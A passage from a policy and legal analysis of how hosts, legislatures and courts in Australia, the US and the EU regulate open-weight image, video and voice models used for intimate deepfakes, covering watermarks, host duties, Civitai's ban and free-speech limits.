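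### The target of an intimate deepfake

A label saying "AI-generated" does little to reduce the harm when someone makes a nude picture of a classmate, because she is humiliated even if everyone knows it is fake. The label also makes little difference to whether the picture must be removed in the United States, because the TAKE IT DOWN Act covers both real and synthetic images. A platform cannot simply block every watermarked nude image either, since some show consenting adults or no real person.

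A mark is more useful when other people believe the picture is real. The victim could use a detector's result to convince a school, an employer or a relative that it is synthetic. But if the detector finds nothing, she may be worse off, because people may take the missing mark as proof that the picture is real. SB 1000's author cited a similar concern about visible labels as a reason for revising the Act.

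### The investigator

A hosted service can embed a different number in each file and match it to an account, so its watermark can lead the police to a suspect. A watermark trained into open weights identifies only the model, which thousands of people may have downloaded. It can still support a case against someone the police have already found, if the same model is on that person's computer.

Watermarks built into open weights would be most valuable for measuring abuse. If popular open models carried them, the Internet Watch Foundation's analysts could count the abuse videos made with each model, and banks could count the fraudulent calls. These counts would be minimums, since careful offenders would use unmarked models or remove the watermark.

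In an individual case, investigators should treat a mark as a lead. The false alarm rate of 3 in 10 million applies to content that nobody has tampered with, and anyone can use an open model to add its mark to a genuine recording. A suspect could mark a recording of his own confession and circulate the copy as evidence that the police had faked it.

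## Duties on the sites that distribute models

A watermark or filter offers no protection against versions of the model published without it. Most people get such versions from a few hosts, and a host can delete a file even after the developer has lost control of it. Australia already regulates hosts directly, and California will do so from January 2027.

### Why hosts are a point of control

Wang, Xu and Lin (2026), in *Monet*, searched eight hosts for image models that their makers advertised for uses that hosts prohibit or restrict, such as explicit images, cruelty or copying protected characters. By the end of May 2026 they had found 23,947 such models, counting each version and each copy separately. Civitai carried 10,678 of these and an archive site listed another 8,318, so these two sites accounted for almost four-fifths of the total.

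*From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026) examines a forum where anonymous users share AI-generated nudes and the models that make them. Of the models shared there, 99.6 per cent had first appeared on Hugging Face or Civitai. Their publishers described 1,451 of the models as sexual, and 864 of those were adapters, each for one particular person. Hugging Face and Civitai could therefore have refused nearly all of these models when users uploaded them.

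Hosts can also act after a release. In 2022 a YouTuber trained a language model on millions of posts from a forum known for hate speech and put it on Hugging Face. Gorwa and Veale write that the company, which had no content policy for such a case, first considered adding warnings and disabling the in-browser version, then blocked access altogether.

Deciding which models to remove is harder than deciding which pictures to remove. A moderator can see what a picture shows, but a model is a file of numbers, and most of the harm depends on what users ask it for. Gorwa and Veale point out that a model can also contain material from its training data, so a host has to judge it both as content and as a tool. In 2023 they thought hosts fell into a gap between the laws on platforms and the laws on AI.

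### Australia's industry standard

Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, has since filled part of that gap with its *Online Safety (Designated Internet Services—Class 1A and Class 1B Material) Industry Standard* (2024). The standard took effect on 22 December 2024 and applies to foreign services to the extent that Australians use them. It defines a "model distribution platform" as a service that lets users upload machine learning models and whose purposes include making such models available.

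A separate category, "high impact generative AI", covers services that let people produce material with a model and that could generate pornography or material too extreme for Australia's classification system. A service falls outside this category if its controls make that risk immaterial.

The duties on hosts mainly concern child sexual exploitation material and pro-terror material. A host must:

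- require every uploader, in its terms of use, to have taken appropriate steps to minimise the risk that the model generates such material;
- enforce those terms when it learns of a breach;
- take appropriate action, such as limiting access, when it learns that someone has used a model to make such material;
- close the accounts of users who repeatedly break its rules on such material, and keep them from opening new ones;
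- run systems that deter and disrupt attempts to use the site for such material.

If the regulator sues a host for not enforcing its terms, the host has to produce evidence of what it did.

The requirement for uploaders is an indirect design-stage obligation. The standard probably does not apply directly to a developer who only uploads weights, because that developer is not running a service. The host must instead make the developer promise that it took precautions before the upload. The standard does not specify the precautions. A company could cite filtered training data, but a hobbyist who uploads an adapter may have taken none, and the host will not know unless it asks.

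Generative services have much heavier duties. They must prevent abusive output, test their models regularly, and detect child abuse material in training data, prompts and outputs. A note in the standard excludes hosts from this category even if they let visitors run the models on their own sites. Hosts also do not have to do the risk assessment required of many other services, unless they materially change what they offer.

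The largest gap concerns adults. In *Unlawful Material Codes and Standards* (2026), a briefing for the Australian Senate, eSafety acknowledges that it cannot use the standards against systemic abuse of adults' images. A host could therefore carry thousands of adapters for making nudes of actresses without breaking these rules, as long as nobody used them to depict children.

### The regulator's dealings with Hugging Face and GitHub

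According to eSafety, Australians had downloaded models from Hugging Face and used them to make child sexual exploitation material, including depictions of real children. After the regulator raised its concerns, Hugging Face changed its terms in November 2025 to require all account holders to take steps to minimise the risk that models they upload will generate such material. The company must enforce these terms when it learns of a breach or risk penalties of up to 49.5 million Australian dollars.

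The new terms apply to every account holder, so an Australian rule has changed the conditions for uploaders worldwide. The effect on what people upload is less clear. By January 2026 eSafety had issued two formal warnings under its industry standards, neither to a model host. One went to a company whose nudify services received about 100,000 visits a month from Australia, and the company then withdrew services from the country.

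GitHub resisted. In May 2025 eSafety told GitHub that it considered the site a model distribution platform. It asked in particular about Stable Diffusion 1.5, because research had linked that model to child abuse images and the site seemed to host a copy that was at least substantially the same.

GitHub replied that it is not meant for distributing models. It blocks ordinary files over about 100 megabytes and limits files in its separate large-file feature to a few gigabytes, and whole models are often larger. It also objected that it does not run the models, so it could not detect misuse or enforce many of the policies the standard requires.

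The regulator's reply in June dealt mainly with the definition. It wrote that distributing models need only be one of a service's purposes, and that GitHub lets users upload a model as several files, even though the site is poorly suited to this. It also counted supporting code and documentation as part of what a host makes available.

The argument about file size is weak for adapters, because many are small enough to fit within GitHub's ordinary limit. The code matters too, since Wang and colleagues found 1,102 GitHub projects, from research software to sexual chat programs, that used models from their collection.

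GitHub's point about misuse is stronger, because a host can see a model's name, description and uploader but not what people do with the model after downloading it. Hosts can still meet the duties, since most of them begin when the host learns of misuse, and police, researchers or users can report it. It is harder to say what a host must then do about a general-purpose model. People have misused the most popular open image generators, so a host that had to delete a model after the first report of misuse could not offer any of them.

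The standard avoids this result by requiring only "appropriate" action, judged by the level of risk and the service's scale and reach. Deletion is clearly appropriate for an adapter made to sexualise a child. The standard gives hosts little guidance on Stable Diffusion 1.5, which has many lawful users.

### AB 853 and notices against tools

From January 2027, California's AB 853, passed in 2025, prohibits hosts from knowingly offering a generative system that lacks the hidden disclosures required by the state's AI Transparency Act. The ban applies even if nobody has misused the system. It could therefore affect general voice-cloning models, which the Australian standard barely covers, because a host would have to refuse any cloning model that it knew added no mark to its output.

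A host could easily check most systems by running the supplied code and looking for the disclosure. But the ban covers only hosts that "knowingly" offer a system without it, so they have a reason not to check. Courts could reduce this problem by treating a complaint, or a model description that mentions the missing disclosure, as knowledge. Adapters may escape the ban, because an adapter alone is probably not a system. A model built to undress people would also satisfy AB 853 if its pictures carried the disclosure.

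Older models are another difficulty. If the ban covers systems released before 2027, a host that knows Stable Diffusion 1.5 adds no durable mark would have to stop offering it in California. If the ban does not cover them, people who want unmarked output can keep downloading the old models from the same sites.

The notice procedure in the NO FAKES bill (S. 4591) would suit adapters better, but the person depicted would have to find every copy herself. Events after Civitai's ban on models of real people suggest that this would be a serious limitation.

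### Civitai's ban and the move to Hugging Face

Civitai used to allow models of real people as long as nobody used them for sexual images. Users could also offer to pay for models they wanted. According to *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (2026), some requests for a real person's likeness carried a notice that permitted only non-sexual, non-commercial use and explained how the person could ask for removal. The notice helped only people who discovered that a stranger was offering to pay for a model of them.

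These notices had not led Civitai to tighten its policy, but pressure from payment companies did on 23 April 2025. Wang and colleagues observed a sudden mass migration of models to the archive site the next day. In May, Civitai announced a ban on all models of real people.

Civitai deleted at least 50,000 models under the ban, according to 404 Media. Its users had begun organising before the deletions, and some shared a program that copied models to Hugging Face in batches. The copies had names such as "Test model", so nobody could find them by searching Hugging Face for a celebrity's name. To find a copy, people entered the model's old name, old address or hash into a separate index, which linked to it.

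404 Media found roughly 5,000 copies, equal to about a tenth of the models that Civitai deleted. The true share may be higher, since users were still uploading copies at the time and may have stored others elsewhere.

Hugging Face responded slowly. Its policy forbade sexual content made without consent, but did not expressly forbid models of real people. According to Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*, the copies were still available more than a week after the first report. The company removed some sexual models after journalists sent it the links, but left others online. One had been available for almost five months, since before Civitai's ban, so the migration added to a problem Hugging Face already had.

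A year later, Hugging Face had removed more of these models but still hosted many others, according to Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official*. One user offered more than a dozen adapters for making nude images of prominent people in and around politics.

A few accounts uploaded much of the archived material, so closing them could have removed many files at once. Hugging Face had not banned the prolific uploaders whom Transformer identified in July 2025, and most of the users from that investigation still appeared to have accounts in June 2026. The Australian standard requires hosts to close repeat offenders' accounts, but only when the offences involve child abuse or pro-terror material.

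### Displacement and friction

Removing a model from one host often moves it to another. *From Celebrities to Anyone* reports that 63 per cent of the shared models had disappeared from their original host at least once but were still available through other links. Wang and colleagues found that 12 per cent of the models in their collection remained accessible after the original host banned them. These percentages do not show how many deleted models survive, because the researchers could count only models that were still available somewhere.

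The supply of openly labelled models of real people seems to have fallen. Hawkins and colleagues counted more than 34,000 on Civitai at the end of 2024, while Wang and colleagues found only 935 across eight hosts by May 2026. The counts are not equivalent, because the first relied on Civitai's celebrity tag, while the second used a short list of keywords and included only models explicitly advertised for the purpose. Both methods would miss an adapter called "Test model". But the difference in method alone is unlikely to explain such a large drop, since Civitai deleted tens of thousands of these models between the two counts.

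Sexual models in general remain plentiful. In May 2026, Kamachee and colleagues searched Civitai and Hugging Face for words often associated with intimate deepfakes and abuse images and found more than 29,000 models. A model's name does not prove what the model does, and they had no comparable count from before the ban.

Since May 2025, people who want nudes of an actress have had to know about the index, because they can no longer find her by typing her name into Civitai. That probably stops some casual users, although Transformer found the index easy to search. Civitai's ban also closed the most popular place to publish new adapters, which users would have needed because few of the people they wanted to copy in 2026 would have been the same as in 2025. The best evidence of the ban's effect would be total downloads across all the large hosts before and after it.

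Displacement on this scale also depended on other hosts accepting the files. The archive site mostly lists links to models stored elsewhere, and those links stop working if the hosts delete the files. A duty on all the major hosts would therefore achieve more than the same duty on one company. *From Celebrities to Anyone* recommends that hosts focus on stopping harmful models before publication, because deletion comes too late once users have made copies.

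### What screening before publication could catch

Hugging Face also hosts apps, called Spaces, which let visitors run a model in their browser. The argument that a host cannot see misuse is weaker here, because people make their requests through the host's own site. AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* (2026) reports that seven of the nine top-ranked image-editing models on Spaces undressed a woman in a test picture when asked. Of nearly 500 apps the group audited, only 3 per cent showed any sign of checking their output.

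AI Forensics also built its own image-editing apps, without advertising them as sexual, and recorded users' requests. Sexual requests made up 73 per cent of the total, and 83 per cent of those, or about six in ten of all requests, sought to undress or otherwise sexualise a person.

The findings drew official attention in France and the United States. France's High Commissioner for Children referred the matter to the European Commission, the French police's reporting service and the media regulator, according to Loupia (2026), in *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA*. US Senator Maggie Hassan sent Hugging Face a letter, published by Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026), asking it to explain its safeguards. The company had reportedly admitted a "gap" in how some developers adopted them, but said filtering prompts or scanning outputs across the whole platform was not technically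 possible.

*Automated Detection of NCII Capability* (Bouchaud and Faddoul, 2026), from AI Forensics, describes a working prototype that finds apps capable of undressing people. It checks whether an app's output is sexual and still shows the face from the input picture, because a nude image that doesn't depict a particular person is not an intimate deepfake. Of the 55 most popular image-editing apps, 83 per cent used the same open-source framework, which lets a program send them requests automatically.

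The method misses apps that sexualise people without undressing them, and apps that generate images of celebrities without an input picture. The celebrity gap is less serious because 96 per cent of the requests for intimate deepfakes that AI Forensics received concerned people who were not public figures. An app's owner could also change it after it passed, so the host would have to repeat the test. Still, the prototype shows that a host can screen apps for the ability to undress people without reading every user's prompts.

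For downloadable models, hosts would need other methods:

| Method | What it could catch | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Compare file hashes with a list of deleted models | Exact copies, whatever their name | Files that someone has altered, and new models |
| Check names, descriptions and sample pictures | Models that openly advertise abuse | Models with generic names and no samples |
| Generate test pictures before publication | Models that undress people, and adapters that always produce the same face | Abilities that need an unusual prompt or another adapter |
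| Inspect the weights without generating pictures | Possibly, models trained on illegal images | Unknown until researchers test it |

Hash matching would probably have caught many of the copies that moved from Civitai to Hugging Face. Civitai publishes a hash for every model, and the archivists used those hashes to help people find the copies, so at least some of the files were presumably unchanged. Uploaders could easily respond by altering each file slightly, but they would then have to update the archivists' index as well. Hosts would also need to share their lists of hashes, as platforms already do for known abuse images.

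Wang and colleagues show that text checks can work at scale because they found their whole collection through keywords and an AI classifier that read public descriptions and sample pictures. They also show that some developers manipulate such checks by putting forbidden words in a model's description so that stricter hosts will block anyone who copies it. A filter that reacts only to words could therefore remove harmless models and miss harmful ones, so a person should review its decisions.

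Checking test images is the best way to protect private people, whose names a moderator would not recognize. A host could load a new adapter into its base model, generate a few ordinary portraits and check whether they all show the same realistic face. If they do, the host could ask the uploader to show that the person consented or does not exist. This would delay artists who invent consistent characters, but the host would not need a database of faces.

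Hosts cannot safely test for child abuse material in this way, because the test could produce illegal images. *Detecting inappropriate material used to train AI image generation models* (2026), a proposal published by the University of Bristol, combines several ways of examining a fine-tuned model's weights and internal signals without producing a picture, but leaves controlled experiments to future work. Until someone runs those experiments, hosts have to rely on hashes, descriptions and reports to identify the models that the Australian standard was mainly written to stop.

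## Free-speech limits and developers beyond a law's reach

Rules for hosts and developers both limit what people may publish, and American courts sometimes treat software as speech. The First Amendment is therefore the most serious legal obstacle to a release duty in the United States. A government must also be able to enforce the duty against the developer, but Wan, Qwen3-TTS and MegaTTS 3 all come from Chinese companies, and many people upload adapters without giving their names.

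### Encryption and DVD software

In the 1990s, US export rules required a licence for sending encryption software abroad and treated posting it online as an export. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, wanted to publish an encryption method he had developed as a student and written as source code, the form of a program that people can read. In *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled for him two to one. It held that the licence requirement was a prior restraint, meaning that people needed official permission before they could speak. Officials had almost unlimited discretion to refuse, applications referred to the President had no deadline, and no court could review the final decision. The court later withdrew the opinion for a rehearing that never took place, so the reasoning is influential but not binding.

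Peter Junger, a law professor, challenged the same rules because he wanted to post encryption code for his students. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that source code is protected speech because programmers use it to exchange ideas, much as musicians use scores. The court considered what code does only in deciding how far the government could regulate it. It chose intermediate scrutiny, under which a rule must serve an important public interest, and the government must show that the harm is real and that the rule will reduce it "in a direct and material way".

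In the DeCSS case (2001), the Second Circuit appeals court applied a similar standard and upheld the ban on posting the DVD-decryption program. The judges accepted that programmers could learn from reading DeCSS. But the ban targeted only what the program made a computer do, so they compared it to a ban on skeleton keys that also covers keys with a slogan on them. The court acknowledged that the government could instead punish people who gain unauthorised access to films. But it held that a rule of this kind need not be the least restrictive one available, as long as it does not burden substantially more speech than necessary.

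The Second Circuit also explained why the law could act before anyone misused the program. Once someone posts it, people around the world can use it and pass on perfect copies, so punishing individual users comes too late. The same reasoning supports duties on developers of open weights.

### Files for 3D-printed guns

Defense Distributed, a Texas company, publishes files for making plastic pistols on a 3D printer. In 2013 the State Department told it to take the files down as unlicensed exports, but people had already downloaded them about 100,000 times. A 2018 settlement would have let the company publish them again. New Jersey then threatened to sue and made it a crime to give such files to people in the state who are not licensed gun manufacturers.

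In *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026), the Third Circuit rejected the company's claim that all code is speech. The court held that the First Amendment does not cover purely functional code with no expressive purpose or use. Whether it covers a particular file depends on the file's technical nature, how people use it, who is communicating with whom, and what the code conveys. The company had not explained which of its gun files could program a printer or what ideas they expressed, and it had declined an earlier chance to add these details. The court therefore upheld the dismissal of the case without deciding whether the files were speech.

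Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) nevertheless reports that the ruling improved technology companies' chances of protection, if they can convince judges that their code is expressive. Defense Distributed has asked the Supreme Court to hear the case, and New Jersey filed its opposition on 25 November 2026, according to the docket for *Defense Distributed v. Davenport* (2026). Defense Distributed's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026) begins with a dispute over whether the case belonged in Texas or New Jersey, so the justices could take the case without settling how the First Amendment applies to code.

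### Whether weights are speech

Weights are less like ordinary writing than any of this code. A training program sets the numbers, and nobody can read a face or voice in them. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that weights mainly instruct a machine, while programmers use source code to share ideas. The Second Circuit had already held that communication with a computer is never protected speech. The Third Circuit drew on older rulings about aeronautical charts, which courts treated as technical products even though they contain information.

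Developers can reply that researchers learn from weights by examining and altering them. This might be enough in the Sixth Circuit, since the court in *Junger* protected source code because programmers could use it to express ideas. In the Third Circuit, a developer would have to show an actual expressive use. A university laboratory that published weights to let others check its findings would have a better claim than the maker of an undressing tool.

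Another argument is that a model's outputs are speech. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* separates this claim from the claim that weights are speech because they resemble code, and finds the First Amendment case against SB 1047, a 2024 California bill on AI safety, quite weak. The argument about outputs is stronger against a duty on image or voice models. DeCSS unlocked existing films, but an image generator makes new pictures, and people have a right to make pictures. American courts also protect the means of producing speech. In 1983 the Supreme Court struck down a special tax on the paper and ink that newspapers used.

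Some writers go further and treat certain models as speech in themselves. An essay published by Lawfare argues that language models are pure speech because they model expressive activity, but it sets aside models built for tasks such as playing Go or predicting how proteins fold. On that reasoning, an image generator trained on art and photographs has a plausible claim to being speech, while a speaker encoder has a much weaker one because it only turns a recording into a list of numbers.

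### The scrutiny a release duty would probably meet

A duty to withhold a speaker encoder would probably face intermediate scrutiny if a court treated the encoder as speech at all, because the duty concerns what the software does and applies regardless of what the cloned voice says. A duty to remove explicit pictures from training data is harder to defend because it singles out a kind of content. A court could apply strict scrutiny, which requires a compelling interest and the least restrictive means.

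The state would answer that it was protecting people from nonconsensual sexual images. The highest courts of Illinois and Minnesota accepted that aim when they upheld laws against publishing such images, in 2019 and 2020 respectively, and Minnesota's court did so under strict scrutiny. But those laws punish the publication of a particular picture, while a filter on training data also keeps a model from generating lawful nudes.

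The evidence may matter as much as the level of scrutiny. For image and video models, a state could point to the jump in celebrity adapters after the release of Flux and to the increase in abuse videos that analysts found. For voice models, it could prove that fraud occurs but not how much of it depends on open weights. The duty on voice models is therefore easier to defend as a rule about function but has weaker evidence behind it. A developer could also argue that neither duty would help "in a direct and material way" if offenders kept their old models or downloaded foreign ones.

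A law that required developers to get an official's approval before every release would resemble the licensing scheme in *Bernstein*. It would need precise criteria, short deadlines and quick access to a court. A law that instead set a measurable standard and penalised developers who released models below it would avoid most of this problem.

A watermarking requirement raises a different objection, because the government would be making people include a message in their work. Courts allow some compulsory factual disclosures in commercial advertising, but neither a free model nor a song made with it is an advertisement. A hidden mark that only software can read interferes less with the work than a visible label, so it is easier to defend.

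### Rulings on sexual content and deepfakes

In June 2025, the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that makes pornographic sites check visitors' ages (*Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*). The law singles out sexual content, but the majority applied only intermediate scrutiny because states may keep such material from children and the burden on adults was incidental. A state could defend consent checks in a similar way. The decision gives less support to a requirement that developers remove a capability, because a filtered model would stop an adult from making a lawful nude picture of herself, whereas adults in Texas can still view pornography after proving their age.

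In February 2025 a federal judge in Wisconsin dismissed a possession charge against Steven Anderegg, whom prosecutors accused of using Stable Diffusion to make obscene images of children who did not exist. The judge relied on a 1969 Supreme Court decision that protects the private possession of obscene material at home. He let the production and distribution charges continue, and the government appealed. If the ruling stands, prosecutors will be less able to act against people who merely keep such images, and duties on suppliers will matter more. The 1969 decision does not protect people who distribute obscene material, so it offers little protection to someone who publishes a model built to make it.

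Laws on political deepfakes have done worse in court. In August 2025 a federal judge in California struck down a state ban on deceptive election deepfakes after a challenge by Christopher Kohls, who had made a parody of a Kamala Harris campaign video. The judge found that the law restricted speech based on its content and that the state had less restrictive options. TechFreedom's *AI Outputs Are Protected by the First Amendment* argues more generally that states have little room to regulate what AI produces and that legislatures are not staying within it. A release duty limited to sexual images of real people is therefore much safer from a First Amendment challenge than one that covers every imitation of a politician.

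The same judge struck down a companion law that made large platforms remove or label election deepfakes. He relied on section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a federal law that shields online services from liability for what their users post. A model host could try the same defence against state duties over the models its users upload, such as those in California's AB 853, though it is unclear whether courts would treat model weights like ordinary posts. Congress can avoid the problem by classifying a person's likeness as intellectual property, which section 230 does not cover. Inserra, who opposes the NO FAKES bill, points out that the bill does this.

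### How the EU justifies its rule

EU lawmakers accept in recital 14 of Regulation 2026/1744 that the ban on sexual deepfake systems interferes with freedom of expression and the freedom to conduct a business. They do not ask whether a model is speech. They argue that the interference is justified by other rights in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, including dignity, private life, equality between women and men, and the rights of the child, which have the same legal status as free expression. In an American court, a victim's privacy is usually an interest the government cites to justify a restriction, not a constitutional right that she holds against the developer.

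Recital 14 also relies on the ban's limits, such as the exception for consent and the requirement of only "reasonable and adequate" safeguards for general systems. These limits make the rule much easier to defend than a ban on open releases would be.

But the recital contains no evidence that safeguards reduce abuse and no explanation of why a less restrictive rule would not work. The EU's Court of Justice can reach a different conclusion. The deadline for a direct challenge to the regulation passed in October 2026, so a new challenge would have to come through a national court, for example in a developer's appeal against a fine. The developer's best argument would be that the only reliable way to comply is to remove nudity altogether, which also prevents the consensual images lawmakers meant to allow.

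### Market rules and foreign companies

The AI Act applies to any company that places a system on the EU market, wherever the company is based. In practice, a regulator has most influence over a company that has property, staff or customers in Europe. Alibaba, which developed Wan, the open video model that people use most for explicit content, has all three. In June 2025 the European Commission made commitments by AliExpress, Alibaba's online marketplace, legally binding under the Digital Services Act. Alibaba is therefore within Europe's reach, although the Commission has not used the new ban against Wan.

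A company with no European business can ignore a European fine. Data protection authorities in France, Italy, Greece and the Netherlands have fined Clearview AI, an American company that built a face-recognition database from photographs on the internet, about €90 million in total. Clearview maintains that European data protection law does not apply to it and has not paid.

Open weights can remain available after a regulator acts against their developer. In January 2025 the Italian data protection authority ordered DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of language models, to stop processing Italians' data, and the company's app disappeared from Apple's and Google's stores in Italy. The order restricted the hosted service, which held users' data, but not the model, so people in Italy could still download the weights from Hugging Face or use them through other companies.

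American states face the same limits within their own country. After New Jersey threatened to sue, Defense Distributed took its files off its website and sold them on memory sticks. It has supplied them online again since 2020 but, according to the Third Circuit, screens out New Jersey residents who lack a federal firearms licence. The threat of prosecution changed the behaviour of an identifiable company in another state, but the company cannot control copies already in circulation.

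### Importers, hosts and domestic businesses

Customs officers cannot stop a downloaded model at the border as they could a radio scanner, and there may be no importer to sue. The AI Act defines an importer as a person or company in the EU that places on the market a system bearing a foreign company's name. A European reseller that offered a foreign nudify program would be an importer, and article 5 would prohibit the sale. A teenager who downloaded the program for his own use would not be an importer, because he would not be placing it on the market.

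Hosts are the closest equivalent to an importer. Hugging Face has offices in France and the United States, and it changed its terms for uploaders worldwide after Australia's regulator intervened. But if Hugging Face had to remove Alibaba's Wan, Alibaba could still distribute it from China through its own host, ModelScope. To stop that, a European government would have to order internet providers to block ModelScope. People can get round such blocks, and blocking the whole site would also cut off thousands of lawful models.

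Payment companies can pressure a host that needs their services, as they did with Civitai, but not a company that gives its model away. American officials can also go only so far in using payment companies this way. In 2015 a federal appeals court ordered the sheriff of Cook County, Illinois, to stop pressing Visa and Mastercard to abandon Backpage, a site that carried advertisements for sex, because he was trying to suppress speech by threatening companies the site depended on. In 2024 the Supreme Court unanimously confirmed that officials may not coerce private companies into punishing speech on the government's behalf. Payment companies may still withdraw on their own, and a legislature may prohibit payments for an illegal service.

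States have more power over domestic businesses that build on a foreign model than over the model's developer. Film studios won in New York against a magazine that posted DeCSS, a program for decrypting DVDs, but Norway's courts later twice acquitted Jon Johansen, the Norwegian teenager who had helped create it, in 2003. A regulator could similarly fine a German app maker whose service uses a Chinese model to create fake nude images of people. If app makers had to use models with adequate safeguards, foreign developers who wanted commercial users would have a reason to add them. These measures would not affect people who run the model at home.

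### Anonymous and collective releases

Some releases have no company behind them. The US Treasury faced this problem with Tornado Cash, a program on the Ethereum blockchain that hides where cryptocurrency came from. It sanctioned the program in August 2022, saying that North Korean hackers had used it to launder stolen money. The program's main components ran automatically, and nobody could change or delete them. In November 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that such code was not property the Treasury could block, and in March 2025 the Treasury lifted the sanctions. Prosecutors had more success against individuals. In May 2024 a Dutch court sentenced Alexey Pertsev, one of the developers, to more than five years in prison for money laundering.

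Once people have copied open weights, no order to the developer can withdraw them. A state can still act against contributors it can identify, but in a collective project each may have supplied only some of the data or computing time. Making whoever publishes the finished model responsible for it would be simpler than dividing responsibility among the contributors, but a group could have a member publish it from a country that does not enforce the law. Hosts could make anonymity harder by verifying the identity of people who upload models with cloning or undressing abilities, but this would also expose researchers and satirists who have good reasons to stay anonymous.

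### Small developers and researchers

Opponents of release duties argue that such duties would strengthen the largest companies. The Abundance Institute's *Public Interest Comment* (2024), a submission to a US government inquiry on open weights, says that open models increase competition among model developers. Farahany, a law professor, describes a related concern that some calls for regulation might protect profitable business models more than the public. This concern has some basis in voice cloning, because companies such as Mistral sell cloning as a hosted service and would gain if nobody could release a free alternative.

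The argument is weaker for video, where the most important open developer is Alibaba. A duty on base models would fall mainly on large companies that can afford to filter data and test their models. But if only domestic developers had to comply, Alibaba could gain users from smaller competitors that followed the law. Enforcing the law against foreign companies is therefore partly a matter of fairness to domestic ones.

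Lawmakers can exempt small developers, as California did in its watermarking law before it removed the threshold in 2026. A developer's size is a poor guide to risk, since one person can make a harmful adapter and a small team can train a good voice-cloning model. Popularity would be a better basis for exemptions, but a developer doesn't know in advance how many people will download a release. Lawmakers could instead impose cheap duties on everyone, such as using free watermarking code, and require expensive testing only from developers of base models.

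Testing has a fixed cost, so it burdens small developers most. A required test costing €50,000 would barely affect Alibaba but might force a university group to abandon its release. A regulator could run the test itself for small developers. The EU has taken a small step in this direction by giving smaller companies priority in any regulatory sandbox that the AI Office opens, where developers can try out a system under official supervision before releasing it.

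Exempting every non-commercial project would leave out many of the releases that cause harm, because people often share adapters and face-swap tools free of charge. A milder rule could give hobbyists a warning and time to withdraw a model before any fine. This would be fair to people who make honest mistakes, although copies made in the meantime would remain.

Researchers often need a model without its safeguards, which raises a different problem. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT, 2024) sees a wide variety of benefits in open models compared with systems that people can use only through a website or programming interface. It also warns that the First Amendment may require the government to tailor its rules on open models. The EU's ban lets developers build a system with the prohibited capabilities, as long as they do not put it on the market or into service without safeguards.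 The AI Act also exempts systems made solely for scientific research.

A laboratory that posts a model for anyone to download supplies fraudsters as well as scientists, whatever its purpose. An exemption should therefore depend on who can obtain the model. Verified researchers could receive the full version and everyone else a restricted one, though this would delay students and independent researchers without an institution to vouch for them.

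Laboratories could also decide separately how openly to release each component of a model. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026) argue that each component's degree of openness involves trade-offs within and between policy goals. In a voice-cloning model, for example, publishing the training code lets others check the work, but it also helps them rebuild an encoder the laboratory has withheld. A research exemption would therefore have to cover the code and training data as well as the weights.
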